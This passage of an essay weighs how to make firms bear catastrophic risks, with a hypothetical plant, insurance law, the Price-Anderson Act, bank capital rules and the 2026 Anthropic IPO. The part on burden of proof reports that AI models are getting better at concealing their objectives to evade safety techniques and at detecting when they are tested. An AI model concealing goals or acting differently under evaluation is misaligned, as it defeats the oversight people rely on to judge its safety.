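Taleb and Sandis conclude that anyone whose actions might harm others should be exposed to some of the damage. They cite the Code of Hammurabi, from about 3,800 years ago, under which a builder was to be put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. A builder knows about a weak foundation even if he hides it from an inspector. The penalty may also be financial, as long as it is large enough to deter him.

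Taleb and Sandis also favor exposure because it removes dangerous people. A reckless driver eventually crashes and stops endangering others. This filter would be far too slow for the plant. Even an owner so careless that his yearly risk was 1 in 1,000 would last a thousand years on average, and the accident that removed him would also destroy a town. Exposure can also fail to make people careful. They acknowledge research on overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result.

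### Making the firm insure

If the firm had to buy insurance for the full $10 trillion, it would pay for the risk every year instead of after an accident that would bankrupt it. It would not buy such a policy voluntarily, because a fair premium would be $100 million a year, and $99.95 million of that would cover losses the firm would never have to pay without insurance.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analyses the effects of laws that require people to have a certain amount in assets or insurance before they take up a dangerous activity. The table applies this to the plant and leaves out the owners' future income.

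| Amount the firm must have available | Owners' expected yearly cost | Saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Its own $5 billion | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| $100 billion | $1 million | $500,000 |
| $10 trillion | $100 million | $50 million |

With full cover, the owners would still earn $1.9 billion and keep the plant open, but they would also install the cooling system if the insurer lowered the premium for it. An insurer can check whether a cooling system exists, but it can't easily check how well the owners train their operators. Shavell shows that insurance tends to weaken the incentive to be careful when the insurer can't easily check care, since the insurer pays for the accident. This is a problem for a firm that could have paid for most of the harm itself, but it matters little here because the plant's owners had an incentive of only $25,000 without insurance.

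A strict requirement can also stop worthwhile activities. A new company might have a medicine that would save far more lives than its factory endangered, but be unable to pay the premium before it had sold any. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best requirement may be lower than the full harm. His model assumes that care changes only the probability of an accident. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assume instead that care changes the size of the harm, and find that banning judgment-proof people from the activity can be best. The plant's owners control both the probability and the size of the harm, since they choose the site as well as the equipment.

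The biggest obstacle is that no insurer has $10 trillion. An insurer with $100 billion would itself be judgment-proof, and its expected payment would be only $1 million a year. It could profitably sell a "full" policy for $2 million, a fiftieth of the proper premium, and the owners would have obeyed the law by buying it. A regulator would have to check both that the firm had a policy and that the insurer could pay.

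Setting the premium is difficult too. *The possibilities and limits of insurance as governance in insuring pandemics* cites the economist Howard Kunreuther, who holds that a risk is insurable only if the insurer can identify and price it. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, which discusses research that might start a pandemic, proposes capping liability at a fixed sum for the whole industry. A large enough cap could still make firms much more careful, and governments could subsidise the models that insurers need. The public would explicitly bear any loss above the cap, as it already does implicitly when no insurer could pay.

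A government could avoid the shortage of capital by charging the owners $100 million a year itself. The charge would affect the owners' decisions even if nobody had $10 trillion in reserve. But officials would have to estimate the risk, and the owners would have an incentive to argue for a lower estimate.

### Damages for disasters that did not happen

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed another way to address the problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the company took.

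Suppose the plant has a small leak every ten years on average, caused by the same faults that could destroy the town. Running the plant for ten years creates $1 billion of expected harm, nearly all of which the owners would never pay for. If a court charged them $1 billion for each leak, which the firm could afford, they would pay about as much on average as the harm they should expect to cause.

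The method depends on frequent leaks. If leaks happened once a century, the firm would have to pay $10 billion for each, twice what it owns. If the first accident destroyed the town, courts would have had no earlier case in which to award the damages. American law is also an obstacle, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has discouraged awards of ten or more times the compensation. A leak that killed two people might lead to compensation of $20 million, and the extra $1 billion would be fifty times that.

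A regulator can instead order the owners to install the cooling system or forbid them to build near a town. Rules like these work even if nobody could pay for an accident. But the regulator needs to know which precautions matter, and the firm's engineers usually know more. Inspectors also have more trouble spotting an inattentive operator than a missing pump.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

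Firms that do have a lot to lose may demand a limit on their liability, as they did in nuclear power. The United States opened the industry to private companies in 1954, but insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. A 1957 government study estimated that a severe accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Reactor manufacturers and utilities told Congress that they would have to withdraw unless it limited their liability. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which set a limit of $560 million per accident, with $60 million coming from private insurance and $500 million from the government.

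The companies maintained that a serious accident was extremely unlikely. If they had looked only at expected cost, a tiny chance of losing everything would hardly have deterred them, just as $50,000 a year does not deter the plant's owners. Directors may reasonably refuse to stake a large company on one line of business, even at very good odds, so the companies' reluctance does not prove that they privately thought the danger was greater. But the law then removed most of this caution among the firms with the most to lose.

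Under the US Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of about $25 million. With some 95 reactors, this comes to about $16 billion. The shared pool gives each operator a financial reason to care how safely the others work, which ordinary insurance would not. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

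The Price-Anderson Act's $16 billion liability limit would cover 1,600 deaths at $10 million each, leaving nothing for property. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the accident at Fukushima, where three reactors melted down, at 21.5 trillion yen, then roughly $190 billion. If damages exceed the American limit, the Act commits Congress to consider what further compensation to provide, so victims would depend on a later political decision.

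People who lived near two planned nuclear stations in North and South Carolina challenged the Price-Anderson Act's limit on liability in the 1970s, and a federal district court ruled it unconstitutional. The court held that the limit had no rational relation to the possible losses, that it encouraged irresponsibility, and that it made the victims of an accident pay for a benefit to everyone. The Supreme Court reversed in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It accepted that the plants would probably not have been built without the Act, so the residents could sue before any accident.

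The Court treated the limit as ordinary economic regulation, which is valid unless it is arbitrary or irrational. It found the limit a rational way to encourage private companies to build reactors, as Congress wanted. Experts thought an accident costing more than $560 million was very unlikely, and Congress had promised to act if one happened. The Court also held that the Act gave victims a fair substitute for their ordinary right to sue, because they would have a guaranteed fund and would not need to prove fault. Without the Act, they might win in court against a utility that had already run out of money, so the Court counted the judgment-proof problem in favor of the limit.

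The Court answered the charge of irresponsibility by saying that the Act left safety licensing intact and that an accident could still bankrupt the utility. The licensing point is stronger, because bankruptcy is a large loss for the utility but its size does not depend on how many people the accident kills. The guaranteed fund the Court cited is a real advantage for victims of a moderate accident, but it shows only that the limit is lawful, not whether Congress should have encouraged the industry on these terms.

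### Banks that expect a rescue

A bank's losses are usually closer to what it owns, so it is easier to make its shareholders bear them. Suppose a bank with $100 billion in assets can make a bet that earns $500 million in 49 years out of 50 and loses $30 billion in the other. The bet loses an average of $110 million a year. But if the shareholders have put in only $4 billion and the bank has borrowed the rest, they can lose no more than that, and the bet earns them an average of $410 million a year.

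A *capital requirement* makes shareholders fund more of the bank. In this example, the bet is unprofitable for them once they have more than $24.5 billion at stake. Real requirements are usually much lower than a quarter of a bank's assets, and the calculation leaves out people who lose their jobs when a failing bank brings down others. The same remedy for the plant would require trillions of dollars.

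Lenders can restrain a bank by charging more interest if it gambles, a power the plant's neighbours lack. But they have little reason to look closely if they expect the government to rescue a large bank. Although no law promises a rescue, the expectation of one, called an *implicit guarantee*, lets the bank borrow more cheaply in ordinary years. Taxpayers bear the cost in a crisis. In 2014 the International Monetary Fund estimated the benefit to large banks in 2011–12 at up to $70 billion in the United States and up to $300 billion in the euro area. The estimates vary widely with the method, because nobody can observe what the banks would have paid without the expectation of a rescue.

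### Anthropic's warning about insurance

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that the company also warns it may be unable to get cover for some AI risks "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

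Insurers have been cautious about much smaller AI losses too. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Cover for moderate losses may well improve, because some insurers now sell AI-specific policies and the market for cyberattack insurance developed in much the same way.

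Anthropic could pay for a great deal itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. If an AI incident killed a million people and each life were valued at $10 million, the $131 billion would cover 1.3 per cent of the loss. Shareholders would have more than that at stake, since CBS News reports that the company's value could exceed $1 trillion. They therefore have a much stronger reason for caution than the plant's owners have, but most of the harm would still fall on other people. The prospectus describes uninsured losses as a danger to the company, and so to investors, who can lose no more than they paid for their shares.

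### Whether full payment would be enough

If an insurer had $10 trillion and the owners paid the full premium, the owners' incentives would be about right, at least if the insurer could observe their precautions. They would run the plant only if they gained more than its expected harm, and buy every safety device worth its cost. But they still would not have asked the residents, and after an accident the money would go to the residents' relatives in other towns.

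Full payment would compensate a failed bank's savers much more completely than residents near the plant, because money can replace lost savings but not lost lives.

Taleb and Sandis regard exposure to loss as a moral requirement as well as an incentive. They think it is immoral to put others at great risk but accept responsibility only when nobody gets hurt. The owners of an uninsured plant do something very similar when they collect $2 billion a year and leave others to bear $9.995 trillion of a possible loss. Suppose a resident has an elderly mother in another town. If the plant killed the resident, her mother would receive almost no compensation, which gives the resident a complaint against the owners that she would not have if they were insured.

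Taleb and Sandis claim that exposure is necessary but allow that it may not be sufficient. Hammurabi's code gave a builder a strong reason to build well, since he would be executed if the house collapsed and killed its owner, but his execution did nothing for the dead owner. A resident could also agree that the insurer had calculated the premium correctly and still refuse to live with the risk, just as a homeowner may turn down a fair price for her house.

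## What firms and investors say against restrictions

Taxes, compulsory insurance and safety rules would take some of the owners' $2 billion or stop them from earning it. Firms and investors who face such restrictions usually argue that the restrictions would do the public more harm than good. They rarely argue that their profit is worth other people's lives. If they are right about the harm to the public, the activity may be justified, but not necessarily by private gain.

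### Everyone benefits, and delay costs lives

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and he called deaths that could have been prevented by AI that was never built "a form of murder". The manifesto also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value they created between 1948 and 2001, while most of the rest went to consumers. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio".

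If the plant were typical in this respect, its total benefit would be $100 billion a year, which is fifty times the owners' $2 billion and a thousand times the expected harm of $100 million. The plant would pass even if the owners were so rich that their own share was given no weight.

But this defence relies almost entirely on the other $98 billion. It would be nearly as strong if a charity ran the plant at no profit, and it would disappear if the owners kept the whole $100 billion. So Nordhaus's estimate supports justifying the plant by its social benefit. Profit matters to this defence only as an incentive, since perhaps nobody would have built the plant without it. If the owners would have built it for $1.9 billion a year, a tax or an insurance premium could take the last $100 million without any loss to the public.

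The estimate is also an average for a whole economy, so it can't show that any particular plant is worth having. Nordhaus worked from profits and productivity, which leave out most damage to outsiders. Critics of the owners can also use his figure. The plant's owners bear less than half of 1 per cent of the expected harm, because they could never pay for an accident. A firm that kept 2 per cent of the benefit and bore 0.45 per cent of the harm could make money from an activity that did four times as much harm as good.

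The claim about delay is more serious, because people who die waiting for a cure are third parties too. Suppose the plant makes a medicine that saves 1,000 lives a year, and a regulator delays its opening by six months while engineers halve the chance of an accident for the next 50 years. The delay causes 500 deaths and prevents only 250 expected deaths, so the regulator should let the plant open. If the original chance of an accident were 1 in 10,000, the same delay would prevent 2,500 expected deaths and be easily justified. At 1 in 50,000, it would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes.

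The same calculation can be done for AI, though with much rougher numbers. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million deaths. A one-year delay would then save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by more than about 1 in 1,300. Someone who thinks a year of safety work would cut that chance from 10 per cent to 9 should therefore want the delay, unlike someone who thinks the work would achieve nothing. Andreessen's charge of murder counts the deaths that delay would cause but not those it might prevent.

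People can also accept his premise and still favour going slowly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lost his father to a disease that later became curable, and he hopes AI will speed up medicine. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he nevertheless promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release new systems.

In banking, the argument is about economic growth rather than lives. In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended plans to revise American banks' capital requirements, saying the changes would match the requirements to actual risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) explains that capital is an expensive way for banks to fund themselves, so a bank that needs less of it may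 lend more, but a bank with too little is more likely to fail. This argument also claims a social benefit, which depends on what the banks do with the savings. If they pay the money out to shareholders instead of lending more, the public takes on extra risk without any benefit.

### A less careful rival would do it anyway

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he said people at the company understand the danger well but feel compelled to race, because they believe someone less careful will get there first if they do not. He called this a "hubristic gamble".

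The argument can be sound. Suppose a careful firm and a careless one both want to build near the same town. The careful firm's plant would have a yearly accident risk of a, and the careless firm's a higher risk of b. Let q be the chance that the careless firm builds if the careful one stays out, and d the chance that the careful firm's presence keeps out a rival that would otherwise have built. If the rival behaves the same way in either case, the careful firm lowers the total risk by building when

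q × d × b > a.

The table shows the total risk to the town, in chances per 100,000 a year, if a is 1 in 100,000 and b is 5 in 100,000.

| What the rival does | Careful firm stays out | Careful firm builds |
|---|---|---|
| Is certain to build unless the careful firm does | 5 | 1 |
| Has a 10 per cent chance of building unless the careful firm does | 0.5 | 1 |
| Would certainly build, but half the time the careful firm keeps it out | 5 | 3.5 |
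| Builds whatever the careful firm does | 5 | 6 |
| Stays out half the time, but otherwise rushes and doubles its own risk | 5 | 6 |

The careful firm therefore also has to show that the rival would probably have built and that its own plant replaces the rival's instead of adding to it. Replacement may be likely where a town has room for only one plant, but several AI companies can sell to the same customers. Even if the rival built too, the firm's building would lower the total risk if its safety research cut the rival's risk by more than a fifth.

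Competition may also close the gap between a and b. If the careful firm must adopt its rival's methods to stay in business, a rises towards b, and once they are equal the firm cannot lower the risk by building. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that AI-driven research could advance faster than its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

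Every firm can also make this argument at the same time. Suppose five firms have equally dangerous plants, and each is convinced that the other four are reckless. Each can truthfully say that four plants would still run if it withdrew. All five therefore build, the total risk is five times that of one plant, and each firm's prediction about the others comes true because they all relied on it. Coxon told Mills that he had sometimes seen "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead.

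A rule that bound all five firms would make the prediction false. The argument about rivals is therefore a reason against one firm stopping alone, but it supports restricting all of them. Anthropic takes roughly this position. Amodei called in 2026 for the industry to "pace the frontier", and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators by itself but will slow down only if its competitors do. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise not to bend to business pressure, because a company that will take as long as safety requires, whatever its rivals do, can't also cite them as a reason to hurry.

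Some restrictions apply in only one country, and foreign rivals may gain from them. Governments can reason about each other as the five firms do. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed a weaker version of the international bank capital rules. Michael Barr, the only governor who voted against it, warned of a "race to the bottom" in which other countries would lower their own standards in response, Banking Dive reported.

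Some people doubt that lowering the total risk would be enough. The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, a chemist who objects to chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a more zealous colleague. Williams thought it too quick to conclude that George must take the job, because what George himself does matters as well as what happens. A resident of the town might still prefer the careful firm's plant to the careless one's, if those are the only options. She would have the same preference if the careful firm made no money, so the argument about rivals does not depend on private gain either.

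### The danger is speculative

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen argued that the fear of AI killing everyone is unscientific. He asked what would test it, what would disprove it, and how anyone would know the danger was near. He thinks critics who can't answer these questions can only repeat that nobody can prove AI won't kill everyone. On this view, people who want to restrict a useful business should first have to show that it is dangerous, since anyone can imagine a disaster.

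Banks make a more technical argument against one of the new capital rules, which would make them hold capital against a tenth of the credit they have promised to customers but not yet lent, even if they can cancel the promise at any time. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian report, gives both sides' arguments. The banks want regulators to reconsider because, they say, they can always cancel before losing money and the rule might force them to offer less credit. The regulators answer that nobody can be sure the banks would cancel in a crisis, and neither side can settle this with evidence from ordinary years.

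How much proof to demand depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose an engineer claims that a plant has a hidden flaw, which raises this year's chance of an accident that would kill a million people from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The managers disagree. Closing the plant for a year to inspect it would cost $2 billion. If the engineer is right, running it for that year would cause 10,000 expected deaths, a loss of $100 billion at $10 million a life. Closing it is therefore worthwhile if the chance that she is right is more than about 2 per cent. A regulator who waited until the flaw was more likely than not would be requiring a probability about 25 times as high as the one that justifies closing the plant.

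A regulator still need not close the plant whenever somebody alleges a flaw. If the engineer could not say what was wrong or why it might cause an accident, her chance of being right could easily be below 2 per cent. Andreessen can reasonably ask critics of AI for a mechanism and some evidence that it is at work, but he is asking too much if he wants them to prove that a catastrophe will happen before anyone may guard against it.

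Putting the whole burden of proof on critics also gives firms a bad incentive, because the firms control most of the evidence. An owner who might have to close if tests found a flaw would do better not to test. Even firms that want to test may lose the ability to do so. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes models getting better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. The company says that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned, meaning how reliably they pursue the goals people intend, "may decline as a result". Coxon told Mills that models' ability to detect when they are being tested was once science fiction but is now "just a daily fact" of the work. This makes a clean test result less reassuring, though it doesn't show that a model will kill anybody.

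Some of the people who know the technology best also do not consider the danger speculative. Evan Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic and was still working there when Coxon resigned. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. According to the news site The State of AI, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10 per cent and said the company did "not yet have a plan" for aligning a superintelligence.

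Hubinger may be wrong, and colleagues who share his assumptions may be wrong in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But if the plant's own head of safety put the chance of it destroying the town at more than 10 per cent, few people would ask the residents to prove the danger. His opinion would be reason enough to require the owners to respond with evidence of their own.

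### Investors read the warnings and bought

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of the rocket and AI company SpaceX. According to an Associated Press report carried by Mint, Anthropic warns that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them or let them operate with high autonomy. Nolan reports that the company acknowledges this concern "within our organization".

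Brian Mulberry, a market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told the Associated Press that such transparency is "one of the things that's great" about American capital markets. Companies must disclose their risks clearly so that people can decide whether to invest. A company that has done so has dealt honestly with its investors, and adults may generally gamble with their own savings. The flotation went ahead on 19 November. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each, and the first trade was at $111.50. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) notes that this happened despite public fears that the technology threatens lives and livelihoods.

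A buyer who read the warnings agreed to risk $83 a share, but she had no authority to agree to anything on behalf of people who hold no shares. Even if 100 million people came to own part of Anthropic, directly or through a pension fund, almost 99 per cent of the world's population would not. The prospectus warns shareholders about a catastrophe that could also harm everyone else.

The warnings are written for investors rather than bystanders. The prospectus has to describe what could hurt the investment, so it presents a serious safety incident as something that could bring bad publicity and stricter regulation and "adversely affect our business". American law lets people who bought the shares sue over a misleading prospectus but gives bystanders no such claim. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that investors were being asked to fund a race in which capability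 could outpace safety. He called this "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences" rather than an ordinary technology risk.

Disclosure might protect outsiders indirectly if it made dangerous companies pay more for capital. Investors who feared an accident at the plant would offer less for its shares, and the owners could raise the price by making the plant safer. As the previous section showed, this effect is small when the possible harm far exceeds the firm's value, and it disappears when the harm is human extinction. An investor choosing between Anthropic's shares and a government bond would lose both if everyone died, so the danger gives her no financial reason to prefer the bond. Refusing to buy the shares would not make her safer unless enough other investors also refused. A high share price is therefore not evidence that investors think the risk is negligible.

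Investors who did want more caution could not insist on it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven founders hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote, and that a trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust. This may well improve safety by letting the founders resist investors who want faster growth. But it also means that the warnings went to investors, who accepted them, and not to the founders and the trust, who control the risk.

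The prospectus has some value to outsiders as evidence. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks, so a warning alone does not show that the danger is likely. Still, after a disaster, Anthropic could not easily claim that nobody had foreseen it. A regulator proposing a restriction could also quote the company's warning to anyone who called the danger imaginary.

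### Restrictions protect the biggest firms

Investors often suspect that a company that warns about its own product wants to keep competitors out. Andreessen borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers in AI are chief executives who would make more money if regulation limited the market to a few approved companies.

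The economic reasoning is sound for some rules. A rule that costs every developer $5 million to follow adds 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million model but only 0.5 per cent to that of a $1 billion model, which puts the small developer at a disadvantage even if it is just as careful. This is a reason to write rules that cost less for less dangerous activities, but not to exempt a small firm that endangers as many people as a large one. A plant that earned only $20 million a year and could kill the same million people could not afford a $30 million cooling system. If the rule closed the plant, society would lose $20 million and avoid $100 million of expected harm.

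In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill that covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

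Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, campaigned against the bill. Some opponents claimed that founders could go to prison. This could have happened only to someone who knowingly lied to the state, and legislators later dropped that provision. The investors had a better argument, that a rule might hurt small firms even if it exempted them. Many start-ups build on models that large companies release free for anyone to modify, and a large company could stop releasing its model if it might be liable for what others did with it.

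The positions companies took on SB 1047 do not fit the bootleggers' story very well. If the bill would have handed the market to the largest companies, they would have had reason to support it, but Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, supported it, and Anthropic said after winning some amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could be just as dangerous. Investors had made nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill would burden small companies. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also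 protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not require developers to be able to shut down their models.

In banking, it is the largest firms that have fought the restriction. As the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Barr tried twice to raise capital requirements for the biggest banks, first by 19 per cent and then by 9 per cent, according to Banking Dive. The banks lobbied hard against the plans. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 for a much weaker version, which Portfolio estimates would lower the biggest banks' requirements by about 5 per cent. The Congressional Research Service puts the total cut, including other recent changes, at 5.6 to 7.9 per cent, depending on the type of bank. On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected the rules to be final before the end of the year, and Portfolio reported that bankers no longer expected major changes to the text.

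Greg Baer, head of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobbying group for large banks, defended an earlier cut in capital requirements by saying that it would leave those banks "exceedingly well capitalized" (quoted in FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements*). American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* quotes Barr calling the March proposals "unnecessary and unwise". Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis*, written with the business law professor Jeremy Kress, likewise argues that the proposals would substantially weaken the rules for the largest banks.

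Shareholders in the bank described earlier had $4 billion at stake and gained $410 million a year on average from a reckless bet. A 5 per cent cut in capital under the lighter rules would raise their average gain by $4 million and leave others to bear another $200 million in losses if the bet failed. Even the 19 per cent increase under the stricter rules would have lowered the gain only to about $395 million, so the bet would still have been attractive.

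Barr also warned in a dissent (Federal Reserve, 2025) that cutting one of the biggest banks' requirements would help them compete against community and regional banks. This is a fair point about that rule, though the full set of changes also lowers smaller banks' requirements by similar percentages. Either way, if strict capital rules mainly protected the biggest banks from competition, their campaign against those rules would be hard to explain.

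### Whether the warnings are marketing

A warning that a product might end the world also advertises how powerful the product is. The State of AI argues that for years Anthropic gave up little by talking about existential risk, and that this talk set it apart from competitors. The Associated Press notes that the company seeks business customers by stressing safety.

Coxon's resignation is difficult to explain this way. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Mills that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He also said that executives and senior researchers tend to tone down in public the fears they express in private. If so, the public warnings understate what insiders believe.

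The prospectus gives this some support. A company that used extinction as a sales pitch would presumably emphasize it when selling $81 billion of shares, but Mowshowitz finds that the document mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound more like a normal company. In September, before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called causing the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how the lawyers would handle it.

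Even a self-serving warning can be true. If the owner of a safer plant warned a town that a competitor's plant might explode, the residents should not ignore him just because he would gain customers. They should check both his claim and the rule he proposed. An expensive licence would keep new firms out without affecting his own business. A limit on how fast anyone may develop more powerful AI would restrict the leading companies most and give the others time to catch up. Coxon favours agreements between American companies to limit the speed of development, and thinks that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Such a ban would cost the companies that employed him a great deal of money.

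## What regulators and courts say about improbable catastrophes

A rule that bound every firm would answer the argument about reckless rivals. Legislatures, regulators and judges could each make such a rule, but they often decline. Their reasons differ from the owners' because they do not keep the $2 billion. Some officials think that guarding against one unlikely disaster will cause other harm, and judges may lack legal grounds to act on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

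### Sunstein's case against strong precaution

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016) describes the *precautionary principle* as the idea that guarding against a plausible threat makes sense before anyone has fully shown that an activity causes the harm. A strong version forbids an activity until its promoters prove it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that this version forbids every option, including doing nothing.

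Suppose the plant makes a medicine that saves 1,000 lives a year. The strong principle forbids running it, because an accident might kill a million people, and also forbids closing it, because patients would die. Running it at half capacity would risk both harms, so the principle forbids that too. Sunstein thinks people miss the difficulty because they look at one danger at a time, usually the new or vivid one, and take for granted the risks they already live with.

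This point applies much less to the original plant, which makes nothing that the example says anyone needs. Closing it would cost the owners money and endanger nobody, so the answer under the strong principle is clear. An owner could reply that lost income also kills people, since poorer people spend less on their health. The economists Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi estimated in 1999 that regulations lead to about one death for every $15 million they cost. At that rate, closing the plant would cause about 130 deaths a year and prevent ten. But their figure is an average for a whole population, and owners who make $2 million a year each are unlikely to go without medical care if the plant closes.

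In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), Sunstein defends a narrower precautionary principle that comes in several strengths. The mildest version requires regulators to take a catastrophe's expected harm seriously even when it is very unlikely, because people tend to neglect dangers they can't easily picture. A stronger version also includes the disaster's knock-on effects, such as panic or the collapse of an industry. An even stronger version lets a government pay more than the expected loss to avoid the disaster, as a homeowner does when she buys fire insurance. Under every version, regulators must consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates.

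Suppose a containment dome for the plant would cost $150 million a year and, by halving the chance of an accident, prevent $50 million a year in expected harm. The mildest version of the principle would not require the dome. A government willing to pay three times the expected harm prevented would just about require it. The principle does not set that multiple, so the official who applies it must choose one, which is the hardest part of the decision.

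Some philosophers think Sunstein gave up on the stronger principle too quickly. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would apply it only when nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the people deciding care little about what they could gain beyond a safe minimum, and the riskier options could end in disaster. In those cases, they should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He adds that the disaster must be realistic. The condition about gains is hard to apply to the plant, because the residents have nothing to gain from it and the owners care a great deal about their gains. A regulator would have to decide whose point of view to take.

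Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) answers the charge of paralysis more directly. He requires consistency, so a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. If the standard is a plausible mechanism by which an activity could kill a million people, the original plant meets it and closing the plant does not, so the principle gives a definite answer. It would still give no answer where both choices could plausibly lead to disaster, and Rendall said that cutting carbon emissions too sharply could do so.

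### Radiation limits that officials call too strict

Nuclear power is a good test of Sunstein's argument because restricting it also causes deaths. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* that nuclear stations had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing coal and gas. A regulator who blocked a safe reactor to protect the public could therefore cause deaths from air pollution.

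In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. In it he accused the commission, which licenses American reactors, of trying to protect people from "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the resulting economic and geopolitical harm. The order requires the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to weigh the benefits of nuclear power as well as its dangers.

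The order also criticizes how the commission limits radiation. The *linear no-threshold model* assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. Regulators combine it with a rule that firms must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when the doses are already within the legal limit. The order calls the model unscientific and says it leads to irrational results, such as protecting people from less radiation than they receive from nature. It tells the commission to reconsider the model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits.

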